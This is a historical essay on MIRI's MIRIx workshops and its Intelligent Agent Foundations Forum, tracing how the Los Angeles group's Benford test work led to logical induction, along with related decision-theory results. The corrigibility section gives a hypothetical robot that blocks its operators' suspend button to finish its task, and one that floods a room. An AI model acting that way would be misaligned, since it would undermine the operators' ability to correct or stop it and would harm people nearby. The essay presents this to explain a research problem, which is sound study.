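# MIRIx workshops and the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum: MIRI's outside research community, 2014 to 2018

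## What MIRI studied, and the workshops it paid others to run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that for most of its history studied how to build AI smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. Between 2014 and 2018 it tried to bring people outside its small staff into that research. Through a programme called MIRIx, it paid the expenses of workshops that other people organised in their own cities. MIRI also built the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public website for technical results, which the AI Alignment Forum replaced in 2018. One outside group, in Los Angeles, did early work that led to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. In its review of 2016, MIRI described logical induction as possibly its most significant technical result so far.

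Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000, hoping to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky came to think this was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what it then called the Friendly AI problem, which was how to make an AI whose goals are safe for humans. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people who cared about risks from AI, and made mathematical research its focus only in 2013.

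MIRI was short of mathematicians. It began 2014 with a list of open problems and one full-time technical researcher, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director at the time, put most of that year's research effort into attracting new people and making the material easier to learn. In an October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, one participant had argued that technical work attracted exceptionally able people more easily than strategic questions did.

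### The research problems

MIRI's research programme, agent foundations, is the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions, trust its successors and accept correction. Five of its problems recur throughout this history.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical statements that the axioms settle but that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because the theory gives every provable statement probability 1 from the start. Malo Bourgon, who later became MIRI's chief executive, gave two examples in the review of 2015. Someone who has not run a computation can still know that it will not output both a 3 and a 7, so the probabilities of those two outputs should add up to at most 1. Someone who has looked at enough digits of π should guess that 8 and 3 turn up equally often, even without a proof.

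In decision theory, the hard part was the logical counterfactual, meaning what would follow if a deterministic agent took an action that it provably does not take. Suppose a program must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar note. Its code determines which note it takes, so taking the other is logically impossible, and in classical logic an impossible premise implies anything. A program that chooses by searching for proofs can therefore find a proof that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, and so take the five. Because it never takes the ten, the statement it proved is vacuously true, and a proof checker would find no error in the reasoning.

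Self-trust becomes a problem when an AI builds or becomes a successor. Imagine a program that acts only on what it can prove safe, and that is about to hand its work to a new version with the same axioms. It needs to conclude that whatever the new version proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem stands in the way. If a formal system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can already prove P:

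if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P,

where □P means "T proves P". A consistent system therefore cannot vouch for its own proofs in general. The program could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then every generation would be weaker than the last. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. A partial way round it came in 2015, when Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used a theorem prover to specify an infinite chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, provided that none of them can put off a task forever by delegating it.

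In a talk at Google, MIRI introduced the other two problems, corrigibility and value learning, using the example of a robot that fills a cauldron and has a suspend button. Corrigibility is the property of an AI that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. If the robot scores one point for a full cauldron and none otherwise, and someone reaches for the button while the cauldron is half empty, blocking the button scores higher than letting them press it. Adding points for being suspended does not obviously help, since with too many of them the robot's best action is to press the button at once. Value learning, which MIRI also called value specification, is the problem of getting a system to learn what people care about when nobody can write it all down. The robot's score doesn't account for the state of the floor, so flooding the room doesn't lower it.

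Bourgon rated progress in 2015 as better than expected on logical uncertainty, modest on decision theory and self-trust, and limited on corrigibility and value learning. None of these five problems required a laboratory or much computing power. A few people with a whiteboard and the right background in logic could in principle work on any of them, which is a large part of why MIRI could hope to hand them to outside groups.

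### From invitations to MIRIx

Before 2014 an outsider who wanted to do this work depended mostly on an invitation. MIRI's *Research Workshops* page lists seven workshops between November 2012 and May 2014, all in Berkeley except one in Oxford, with between four and thirteen participants each. The three-week workshop of April 2013 led to a paper showing how programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. MIRI also hired through the workshops. Fallenstein and Nate Soares, the two researchers who joined in April 2014, had both attended workshops in 2013. But there were few places, and all nine participants in the only research workshop MIRI held in 2014 had been to earlier ones.

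Some of the people working on decision theory also corresponded on a closed email list. LessWrong, a group blog on rationality and AI, was open to everyone, and its readers sometimes discussed decision theory at local meetups. *Meetup : Canberra* (2014) announced one at which Jan Leike, a doctoral student who had been at the Oxford workshop, would introduce evidential and causal decision theory.

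MIRI announced MIRIx on 29 May 2014, naming it after TEDx, which lets outsiders run their own TED-style conferences. Mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers (those who work with logic and probability) could apply through MIRI's website to run a workshop, and MIRI reimbursed the organisers' expenses. Sometimes a MIRI research fellow also joined a group's first meeting, in person or by Skype, to give tutorials and answer questions. A workshop could be as simple as some friends reading MIRI papers over snacks and then going out to dinner, or as involved as several days of research on one approach.

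MIRI gave three reasons on the programme's page for funding the workshops: to get more people to know and think about the problems, to find researchers to invite to its own workshops, and to find researchers to hire. The last two are recruitment, and MIRI did not list producing theorems at the workshops as a reason. Muehlhauser's review of 2014 similarly places MIRIx in the organisation's "prospecting and development pipeline". *A forum for researchers to publicly discuss safety issues in advanced AI*, a MIRI post from December 2014, mentions the workshops alongside two documents for newcomers, a study guide and an overview of the open problems.

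Workshops varied depending on who attended. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, hosted one to develop a technical agenda for AI safety. Its participants, who included the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and the researcher Paul Christiano, already knew the field.

A weekend in Seattle in August 2014 was probably closer to what MIRI had in mind. *MIRIxVancouver workshop*, a planning thread that Evan Gaensbauer (2014) opened for Vancouver, includes a good account of it. The group spent most of the weekend working through notes and exercises that Quinn Maurmann, the Seattle organiser, had written on model theory, Gödel's theorems and Löb's theorem. They started a MIRI paper, on defining truth in a logic with probabilities, only in the second half of Sunday, and got through half of it. Maurmann guessed that something like Löb's theorem should hold in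 that logic, and it took another week or two to find out why the proof failed. Maurmann wrote up all of the reasoning and linked it on LessWrong, where nobody discussed it.

The weekend produced a failed proof and no public response. It did rather well by MIRI's second aim, because Maurmann attended MIRI's first introductory workshop on logical uncertainty in May 2015.

### How far it spread

By the time of the 2014 review, about 85 people had attended at least one MIRIx workshop and 14 groups were active. MIRI had hired James Cook, a MIRIx participant, on contract to look after the programme and help it grow, and was starting to pay especially productive participants to do part-time research from home. It was also inviting promising group members to its own workshops, and it held six of these in the summer of 2015. Muehlhauser still thought recruitment in 2014 had fallen short of the plan,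 mostly because MIRI lacked the staff to run it.

MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015. If there were still about 14 groups, each held an average of two to three sponsored events that year, which is not much for a research group, although groups could also meet without claiming money. MIRI's review of 2016 gives the number of events only as "dozens", and its review of 2017 does not mention the programme. There is no attendance figure after the first one, so we can't tell whether MIRIx kept reaching new people or settled into the same few circles.

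The last version of the programme's page lists 15 groups. Five were in the United States (Cambridge in Massachusetts, Columbus, Fort Collins, Los Angeles and Seattle) and six in Europe (Cambridge, Oxford, Prague, Stockholm, Zagreb and Zurich). The other four were in Vancouver, Canberra, Tel Aviv and Kagoshima, Japan. This is an impressive spread for a programme that cost MIRI some travel and food, but a listed group was not necessarily active.

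A MIRIx workshop could be slow to start, as it was in Vancouver. In September 2014 Gaensbauer and Andrew McKnight proposed one for October. The replies were friendly, but most expressed doubts about the dates or about understanding the papers. McKnight suggested the last weekend of October. In late November he instead announced something "a bit smaller than a MIRIx", an afternoon on corrigibility for at most about ten people. On New Year's Day Gaensbauer was still describing a workshop as the sort of thing he could put together. More than four years later, MIRI was advertising that the same two organisers were looking for more people.

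The record for Canberra and Tel Aviv is mostly about individuals. Tom Everitt, the Canberra contact, worked at the Australian National University. His *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveys the known safety problems of artificial general intelligence and the research on solving them. This is good evidence that he was a serious researcher, but it doesn't show what the MIRIx group did. MIRI listed two contacts for Tel Aviv, Joshua Fox and Vanessa Kosoy. Kosoy came to the same May 2015 workshop as Maurmann, and that year MIRI took Kosoy on as a paid research associate, working on a separate approach to logical uncertainty that draws on complexity theory. This looks like the path into research that MIRI wanted MIRIx to open, but I would not count it as a success of the programme without knowing whether the Tel Aviv meetings played a part.

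### The field guide of 2019

In 2019 MIRI announced that Daniel Hermann was starting a group in Irvine, California, and that the Seattle group was restarting. MIRI had also written a handbook for all the groups, the *Alignment Research Field Guide*.

The guide opens by arguing for more groups with an analogy. A solid iron cube one metre on each side weighs about 16,000 pounds. If a person can lift 100 pounds, some 150 friends should be able to move it, but its surface area is so small that only about ten people fit around it. MIRI's researchers thought that alignment research also had too few places to get a grip on the problem. Independent groups would add such places, and MIRI wrote that it did not want to be the authority on which kinds of thinking were worthwhile.

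The image of people pushing a cube is persuasive about access but less so about what happens next. People can combine their strength on a cube without talking, but mathematicians in Zagreb and Kagoshima can combine their work only if each group learns what the other has found. To help with this, MIRI only suggested that groups consider swapping minutes or sending each other visitors.

Most of the guide is practical. In it, MIRI argues mainly against the belief that one must study everything before contributing, because there is always more to read. It advised a group to begin by writing down what its members do not understand, then pick the question that interests them most and refine it into a claim that is definitely true or false. Reading and discussing existing material should take up less than half of the meetings, ideally less than a third. The Seattle weekend would have far exceeded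 that limit, yet two people in the Vancouver thread thought Maurmann's prepared exercises were critical to it. Perhaps both are right, and a group needs such exercises at its first meeting but has to give them up by its fifth.

MIRI told founders to try doing research with one or two other people before inviting anyone else, and then to add three to six newcomers rather than twenty. It advised groups to elect a president who could set the agenda and choose between good options. A meeting might alternate 45-minute discussions in small groups with short reports to everyone. MIRI put particular emphasis on food, telling organisers to ask what a 15% improvement in the group's thinking and mood would be worth and to spend, or ask MIRI to spend, accordingly. In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire, who joined MIRI's staff the next year, had given the Vancouver organisers some of the same advice, telling them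 to bring snacks, find whiteboards, split into subgroups and get projects started.

The most distinctive part is about conversation. MIRI's researchers had found that technical discussions go better when two people do most of the talking in any five minutes. One of them, the transmitter, tries to explain an idea that may be half-formed or wrong. The other, the receiver, restates it in different words, writes it on the board as formally as possible, asks questions that would distinguish between two readings of it, and holds back criticism until there is a definite proposal. Everyone else listens for places where the two misunderstand each other, and speaks perhaps a tenth of the time. This is meant to keep people from dismissing a new idea before they find out whether it has merit.

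MIRI also wanted groups to be selective. It thought attending meetings should be separate from membership, and that a known person or committee should be able to turn people away without giving reasons. This conflicts slightly with the aim of exposing more people to the problems, though it makes sense for a group that hopes to prove results. The researchers described their models of group dynamics as half-baked, and they drew on their own experience rather than comparing MIRIx groups that had succeeded with ones that had folded.

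### The end of the programme

MIRI now states on the programme's page that MIRIx has been discontinued as of 2024, but gives no reason there. Its January 2024 strategy update, June 2024 newsletter and end-of-year update do not mention MIRIx.

MIRI began to move away from the kind of research that MIRIx served in 2017, when it took up more engineering-heavy work and stopped publishing many of its results. This probably hurt the groups that met to read MIRI papers. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer research had largely failed. According to MIRI (2024), the organisation began to scale back its alignment research around then, and in 2023 it turned towards public communication and policy because it had concluded that the research was going far too slowly to prevent disaster. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives a second reason for the change, which is that its leaders had become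 somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained in that month's newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected its work to yield significant results in the time available. MIRI had set up MIRIx to find people for its workshops and staff, and the likeliest explanation for the end of MIRIx is that MIRI stopped pursuing the research those people would have worked on.

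## The Los Angeles group and the path to logical induction

The Los Angeles group has the strongest research record of all the MIRIx groups, and it held its first workshop a month before MIRI announced the programme. Scott Garrabrant, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Abram Demski, of the University of Southern California, founded the group. Garrabrant later recounted the events of 2013 to 2016 date by date in his *History of the Development of Logical Induction*.

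In 2013 Garrabrant was working on logical uncertainty by himself. He planned to give every sentence of a mathematical theory a starting probability, find sets of sentences whose probabilities should add up to 1 but didn't, move their total closer to 1, and repeat. He conjectured that the process would converge, but had no proof. That December he described it to Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person from the local LessWrong meetup. Demski had published a method for the same problem in 2012, and thought Garrabrant's was either wrong or equivalent to his own. Garrabrant came to agree, and to think Demski's version was better.

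Almost nobody else was working on this problem, and Garrabrant attributes the meeting to luck. MIRI played at most an indirect part in it, since Garrabrant had never contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop.

### The workshop of April 2014

On 20 April 2014, Garrabrant posted *Southern California FAI Workshop* (FAI stands for Friendly AI) on LessWrong, inviting anyone interested to a one-day workshop the following Saturday at a university institute in Playa Vista. The organisers, members of the Los Angeles LessWrong group, modelled it on MIRI's workshops and suggested five MIRI papers as reading. They described themselves as "in no way affiliated" with MIRI, except that some of them had attended its workshops. Garrabrant changed the post's original title, "Mini-MIRI Workshop", after a reader pointed out that it implied an affiliation. MIRI did pay for the food. The group's second meeting,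 on 14 June, was called MIRIxLosAngeles, and Garrabrant later called the April workshop the first MIRIx.

The organisers ruled out discussion of how to make an approximate Bayesian reasoner fast enough for the real world, because they wanted to follow MIRI's guidelines on research that might increase existential risk. As Demski understood it, the rule of thumb was to publish work that helps Friendly AI in particular and withhold work that helps AI in general. A commenter objected that people with an exciting idea have a strong motive to convince themselves that it is safe.

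Nine people came on 26 April and worked from ten until five without much of a break. According to Garrabrant's *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop*, they spent most of the day on probability distributions over consistent theories. But one participant remembered three topics getting equal time: how to build a truth predicate weak enough to get round Löb's theorem but still useful, Demski's method, and what to do with a set of probabilities that contradict each other. Garrabrant replied that the last two counted as what he had described, and that "majority" might have been a better word. The same participant reported that the hosts discussed contradictory probabilities for another seven hours after the workshop.

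The idea that kept them up was geometrical. Give every sentence its own axis, so that an assignment of probabilities to all sentences is a single point in a space with infinitely many dimensions. A coherent probability assignment is one that respects every logical relation between the sentences, and these relations are linear equations such as

P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

The coherent points therefore all lie in a flat subspace. The group hoped to take a simple incoherent point, such as the one that gives every sentence probability 1/2, and project it onto the subspace to find the nearest coherent point. No program can compute that point exactly, but Garrabrant knew of a procedure that would converge to it.

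Within days he had seen why it fails. Take three sentences of which exactly one is true, so that coherence requires x + y + z = 1, and start from (1, 1, 0). The coordinates add up to 2, which is 1 too many. The direction perpendicular to the plane is (1, 1, 1), so the projection removes the excess equally from all three:

(1, 1, 0) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3).

The result adds up to 1, but the third sentence has a probability of −1/3, which is meaningless. A commenter suggested projecting onto only the part of the plane without negative coordinates, which here would give (1/2, 1/2, 0). Garrabrant answered that this might not carry over to infinitely many dimensions. He had also wanted to reach the answer through a series of small local corrections, and he saw no way to do that with the extra constraints.

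He still counted the day as a success. The group had an email list and a plan to meet monthly, and it had introduced several mathematically minded people to the subject. The participant who disagreed about the timetable claimed to know little mathematics and went home excited about it.

### The Benford test

Garrabrant and Demski later gave up on Garrabrant's 2013 proposal too, because under it, learning one fact could drastically lower the probability of another. In August 2014 they visited MIRI and presented it anyway to Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. They also discussed what probability to give to a very late digit of π being 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a new project, which he called the Benford test, to the Los Angeles group.

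Demski's method, like others of the time, gave sensible probabilities only after unlimited thinking. By then every provable sentence has probability 1 and every refutable one has probability 0, so the method is in effect about sentences that the axioms leave open. It doesn't help someone who has to guess now. In a forum post that MIRI quoted in *New paper*, its announcement of the group's results, Garrabrant explained how to study such guesses mathematically. One asks a program harder and harder questions as it gets more time to think, and checks whether its answers to the whole sequence approach the right value.

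Benford's law suggests a sequence for which the right probabilities are fairly clear. In many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% begin with a 1 and only 5% with a 9. Garrabrant's forum draft, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, applied this to the Ackermann numbers, which are 1↑1, 2↑↑2, 3↑↑↑3 and so on. One arrow means exponentiation, and each further arrow repeats the previous operation. The second Ackermann number is 4. The third is a tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high, each the exponent of the one below, and nobody is likely ever to know its first digit. Someone who must quickly estimate the probability that this digit is a 1 can do no better than log₁₀(2), or about 0.301.

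The exception is when n is a power of 10, because the nth Ackermann number is then also a power of 10 and its first digit is certainly 1. To pass the test, a program's probabilities must approach 1 for those values of n and log₁₀(2) for all others. The published version avoids the exception by using the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 (with n arrows), which are always powers of 3.

Anyone can pass by writing 0.301 into the program. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, therefore defined a general version. It covers every sequence of provable or refutable sentences whose truth looks, to any fast program, like the flips of a coin that comes up "true" with probability p. They required that for every fast program W that picks out some of the sentences,

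|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m,

where r(m, W) is the fraction of the first m chosen sentences that are provable, k(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant. The margin on the right is about as far as genuine coin flips would stray. On every such sequence, the algorithm's probabilities have to converge to p.

The group worked on this for about six months and repeatedly failed. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passes, though he thought it "really hacky and ugly". Given a sentence, it searches for a simple class of similar sentences, then for subclasses that also contain the sentence but have a different proportion of truths. It settles on the probability that holds up best against these subclasses. For example, the class of all Ackermann numbers would give 30% for the thousandth one, but the algorithm would eventually use the subclass where n is a power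 of 10 instead. A forecaster choosing a reference class does much the same thing. The algorithm is far too slow to use because it tries every pair of short programs.

### From Los Angeles to MIRI's staff

Garrabrant expected writing up the result to be a chore, so he decided to ask Luke Muehlhauser for a summer job at MIRI to do it there. He became a contractor instead. MIRI supported the research, and the preprint came out in October 2015 with six authors: Garrabrant, Siddharth Bhaskar and Evan Lloyd, all at UCLA, and Demski, Joanna Garrabrant and George Koleszarik. A shorter version, also titled *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), added Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, as an author. Lloyd presented it in New York that July at AGI-16, a conference on artificial general intelligence,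 and MIRI reported that he was there on behalf of MIRIxLosAngeles.

A proved theorem and a conference paper were a very good result for a volunteer group that met about once a month. Nobody knew, however, whether the new algorithm's probabilities converged on sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Demski's method converged to a coherent assignment but was bad at Benford-style guessing. Garrabrant and colleagues ended the paper by asking whether a single program could do both, the question that led to logical induction. Garrabrant made this his next goal, hoping that the combination would force him to find something less ugly.

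He did most of this work around MIRI. He attended his first MIRI workshop in May 2015, where the timetable set aside time for writing forum posts, and the posts became a large part of what kept him motivated. In July, at MIRI's first summer fellows programme, he defined an intermediate goal. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) gives the definition, of which the main condition concerns three sequences of sentences that a program can write down quickly. If exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is provably true for each n, then

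Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) → 1,

where Mₙ is the algorithm's set of probabilities at step n. Because the sentences change at every step, the algorithm cannot wait to prove each one. It has to pick up the pattern. Garrabrant had no algorithm that could do this, but a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method could.

At a seminar in Berkeley in November, Garrabrant presented a cleaner way to pass the Benford test. It used a technique called "sleeping experts", which combines many hypotheses and lets each one abstain on any day. MIRI announced in its December newsletter that he was joining its full-time research team. By January he had passed a harder version of the test, using a lemma that the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor had proved for something else.

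### The step of February 2016

Garrabrant was walking to work in February 2016 when he noticed that his two goals were special cases of one condition, that no gambler can make unlimited money by betting against the algorithm's probabilities. The probabilities serve as prices for shares in sentences. A share pays one dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The gambler starts with a fixed sum, sees each day's prices, and buys or sells whenever they like.

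Suppose a market fails the Benford test by always pricing "this Ackermann number begins with a 1" at 50 cents. A gambler who sells a share each time collects 50 cents and pays out about 30 on average, for a profit of 20 cents. A gambler can profit from an incoherent market without knowing how often anything is true. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, buying both costs 90 cents and pays a dollar whichever is true. A market that none of these gamblers can exploit must therefore pass the Benford test and become coherent in the limit.

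It was not obvious that such a market could exist, because each day's prices depend on the bets and the bets depend on the prices. For example, no price is right for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Gamblers should buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it will pay a dollar, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it will pay nothing.

Taylor was the first to point out that they could require the gamblers' strategies to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price produces only a tiny change in the bet. A gambler who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then make no bet at some price in between. On the same day, Garrabrant and Taylor showed that a market can withstand every continuous gambler, and that continuous gamblers are enough to enforce both goals.

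They spent the next six months tidying the theory, though the first algorithm they found already had nearly all the properties in the final paper. For much of that time they were unsure whether to make the work public, which recalls the Los Angeles group's rule about dangerous ideas. MIRI released the paper on 12 September 2016.

### The logical induction criterion

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines the criterion in terms of a market, where ℙₙ(φ) is the price of sentence φ on day n. A deductive process D, in effect a slow theorem prover, runs alongside the market and adds to its list of proved sentences each day. A trader is a program that sees the prices up to day n and responds with a continuous trading strategy. It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

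On any given day, what D has proved so far still leaves many possibilities about which other sentences are true, and the trader's holdings have some value under each of them. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and possibilities, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market ℙ is then a logical inductor over D if

no efficient trader exploits ℙ relative to D.

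For example, a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever is not a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. Once D proves the sentence, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on, and it never risks more than it spent before the proof.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose. But a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who has missed a single logical fact, so only a reasoner who knows every theorem is safe. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had called for a weaker standard. Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one, which requires only that no bookmaker with an efficiently computable strategy can win an unlimited amount from the reasoner while risking a limited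 amount.

They also proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Oscar Cunningham summarised the construction in a comment on Yuan (2016), *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post for mathematicians. The algorithm simulates all the efficient traders and combines them into one, weighted so that if any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. Because the combined trader's trades vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. Each day the algorithm finds prices close enough to these that the combined trader can make almost no profit, and publishes them as its probabilities.

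A good deal follows from the criterion. The price of every sentence converges, because a trader could buy low and sell high forever if it kept swinging. The limiting prices are coherent, and a sentence that the axioms leave open never ends up at 0 or 1. More surprisingly, if a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then

ℙₙ(φₙ) → 1,

however long the proofs are. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the announcement of the result, compares this to a mathematician like Ramanujan, whose conjectures kept turning out to be true. A logical inductor would come to trust new ones well before it could check them. If the late digits of π really are hard to predict, it also gives each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

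Logical inductors have accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, too. Their prices for self-referential sentences like the one above move very close to 50 cents, and no fast method can tell which side of 50 cents they will fall on. They also learn to trust their future probabilities over their present ones. They avoid the Löbian obstacle by holding probabilities instead of demanding proof. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, lists twelve properties that a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors for only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten followed. This is probably the best evidence that the criterion captures something real about good reasoning.

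The algorithm is not practical. "Logical Induction" calls its running time "abysmal", and the guarantees hold only in the long run. No one can compute in general how long that is, because a computable limit on how long a logical inductor takes to become confident of a theorem would make it possible to decide whether any sentence is provable, which is impossible. There is also no way to focus the algorithm on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The problem of logical counterfactuals also remained unsolved, since a logical inductor eventually gives probability 0 to an action that the agent provably does not take, and the theory does not guarantee sensible answers about what would have followed from that action.

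The philosopher David Corfield complained in a comment on Yuan's post that the theory did little to explain how mathematicians come to believe a conjecture, often by analogy with another field. Benson-Tilsen replied that if two efficiently generated sequences of statements tend to be true together, a logical inductor will learn the connection. Mike Shulman, another commenter, doubted that many real analogies come as neatly matched sequences. Shulman's doubt seems fair, but Yuan reasonably answered Corfield that the paper was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to reason, and that how people actually reason is a matter for cognitive science.

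### How much of it was the group's work

*Logical Induction* had five authors, all at MIRI, of whom only Garrabrant had also co-written the 2015 preprint. In the slides for a 2016 talk, also titled *Logical Induction*, his co-author Andrew Critch thanked Garrabrant for the core idea, and Benson-Tilsen, Soares and Taylor for developing the theory with him. Critch had not expected a solution of this kind for at least a decade. The paper's acknowledgements include the Los Angeles group, two other MIRIx groups and the summer fellows programme.

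The group's main contribution came earlier, when it gave Garrabrant people to work with while he had no connection to MIRI. The Benford test they worked on became half of the problem that logical induction solved. Demski had solved the other half before the group existed. But the final step depended on Garrabrant being employed to think about the problem full time, in an office with Taylor.

MIRIx's own contribution is harder to judge. Garrabrant and Demski would probably have kept working together without the free meals it provided, and their visit to MIRI in August 2014 may have mattered more than the funding. But the Los Angeles group did give MIRI the recruits it wanted from the programme. In 2016 Demski also accepted a research fellowship at MIRI, to begin after he finished his doctorate.

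## The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum: its rules, writers and results

MIRI wanted a site that anyone could find and read, and that kept to the mathematics of this research. LessWrong covered more than mathematics, and the email list on decision theory was closed.

Benya Fallenstein opened the new forum with a post called *Welcome!*, before the site had a name. Anyone could read the forum, but only people MIRI had invited could post or comment. Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote about decision theory, had prompted its creation, and Fallenstein, Alice Monday and Elliott Jin worked on the code. MIRI asked for name suggestions in December 2014 and publicly launched the site as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum on 18 March 2015.

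Fallenstein hoped that the forum would help MIRI share results faster. The mathematics was not hard to write up, but several results were still unwritten because a stand-alone report also had to explain why the problem mattered, which forum readers would already know. Patrick LaVictoire explained in the launch announcement, *New forum for MIRI research*, that MIRI was also leaving LessWrong because academics sent there to read about decision theory had wondered why people on the same site were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

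### How an outsider got in

Newcomers signed in with a Facebook account, a requirement meant to reduce spam. They could not write posts, but they could submit links to pages on other sites, such as their own blogs. At first only members and the newcomer could see the link. After one member "Liked" it, other members could reply, and after a second Like everyone could see it. Comments from non-members also needed two Likes. People who had linked to a few good pieces of their own work could expect an invitation to become full members, who could post, comment and Like.

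LaVictoire had taken advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and compared the forum's tiers to that site's system of privileges. People had to earn the right to post on MIRI's forum, whereas newcomers to MathOverflow can ask or answer questions straight away and have to earn only further powers, such as voting and editing. LaVictoire defended the restriction by arguing that a good conversation needs serious moderation, and that the public could still watch it and join through a known route.

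The filter seems too strong for a site this small. Members used the forum to try out rough ideas, which is much of what makes such a place useful, but a newcomer with a rough idea had to publish it elsewhere and hope that two members liked it. That probably deterred people who had been to one or two MIRIx meetings.

### Who wrote there

MIRI's launch notice lists eight early posts by Fallenstein, Slepnev, LaVictoire, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Other contributors included Jessica Taylor, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy, Sam Eisenstat and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. Malo Bourgon counted 139 top-level posts by MIRI's researchers and collaborators in 2015, or two to three a week. MIRI's review of 2016 gives no post count.

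Soares became executive director in June 2015, and in a public question session the next week someone asked how MIRI measured its success. Soares's list of measures began with the number of forum posts. It also included papers, workshop attendance and the number of people outside MIRI's staff who had produced a technical result. Soares considered progress on the core problems a very fuzzy measure, so MIRI also tracked things it could count.

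By that standard the forum did well, but its writers were less independent of MIRI than they appear from the list of names. Taylor and Garrabrant joined the staff during 2015. Armstrong, Benson-Tilsen and Kosoy were research associates, a position MIRI began paying for that year. Eisenstat was neither on the staff nor among the associates Bourgon named, and he made one of the forum's best contributions.

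### A conjecture and its two counterexamples

At a MIRI workshop on decision theory in May 2015, Garrabrant proposed a way to recognise some logical counterfactuals. A false φ implies both ψ and not-ψ, so the bare fact that an implication holds tells us nothing about what would have followed from φ. Garrabrant's idea was to compare the lengths of the proofs:

if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

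For example, let φ be the claim that a fast algorithm exists for 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle. Computer scientists have a short proof that φ implies P = NP. If P and NP are in fact different, φ also implies P ≠ NP, but only because φ is false, and proving that it is false would presumably take far longer. The conjecture therefore gives the right consequence, P = NP.

Most people at the workshop assumed the conjecture was wrong and looked for a counterexample. When they failed to find one, they began calling it the "Trolljecture". Garrabrant posted it on the forum and deliberately left it informal. For the time being, "much shorter" could mean half as long, and "legitimate" referred to an intuition that nobody could define.

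Eisenstat replied in the comments with a counterexample found the day before. Fallenstein questioned one step, which seemed to assume more about arithmetic than Eisenstat had stated, and suggested another example that would also work. Eisenstat supplied the missing argument. Fallenstein and LaVictoire encouraged him to turn the comment into a post, and he published a simpler version as *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

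It uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA is consistent but, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, cannot prove its own consistency. An agent A chooses between two actions in a world U. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. Action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. PA cannot prove this, so the agent takes action 2 and receives 5. It would have received 10 from action 1, since PA is consistent.

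PA nevertheless proves that action 1 pays 0. The argument runs as follows:

- Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then PA must be consistent, because otherwise the payoff would be 0.
- The agent takes action 1 only after finding a proof that it pays 10. PA can confirm that the search succeeded, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1.
- Since PA is consistent and proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, it cannot also prove that action 1 pays 0. Adding the original supposition to PA therefore causes no contradiction.
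- So PA together with the supposition proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. The supposition is therefore false, and

PA ⊢ A() = 1 → U() = 0.

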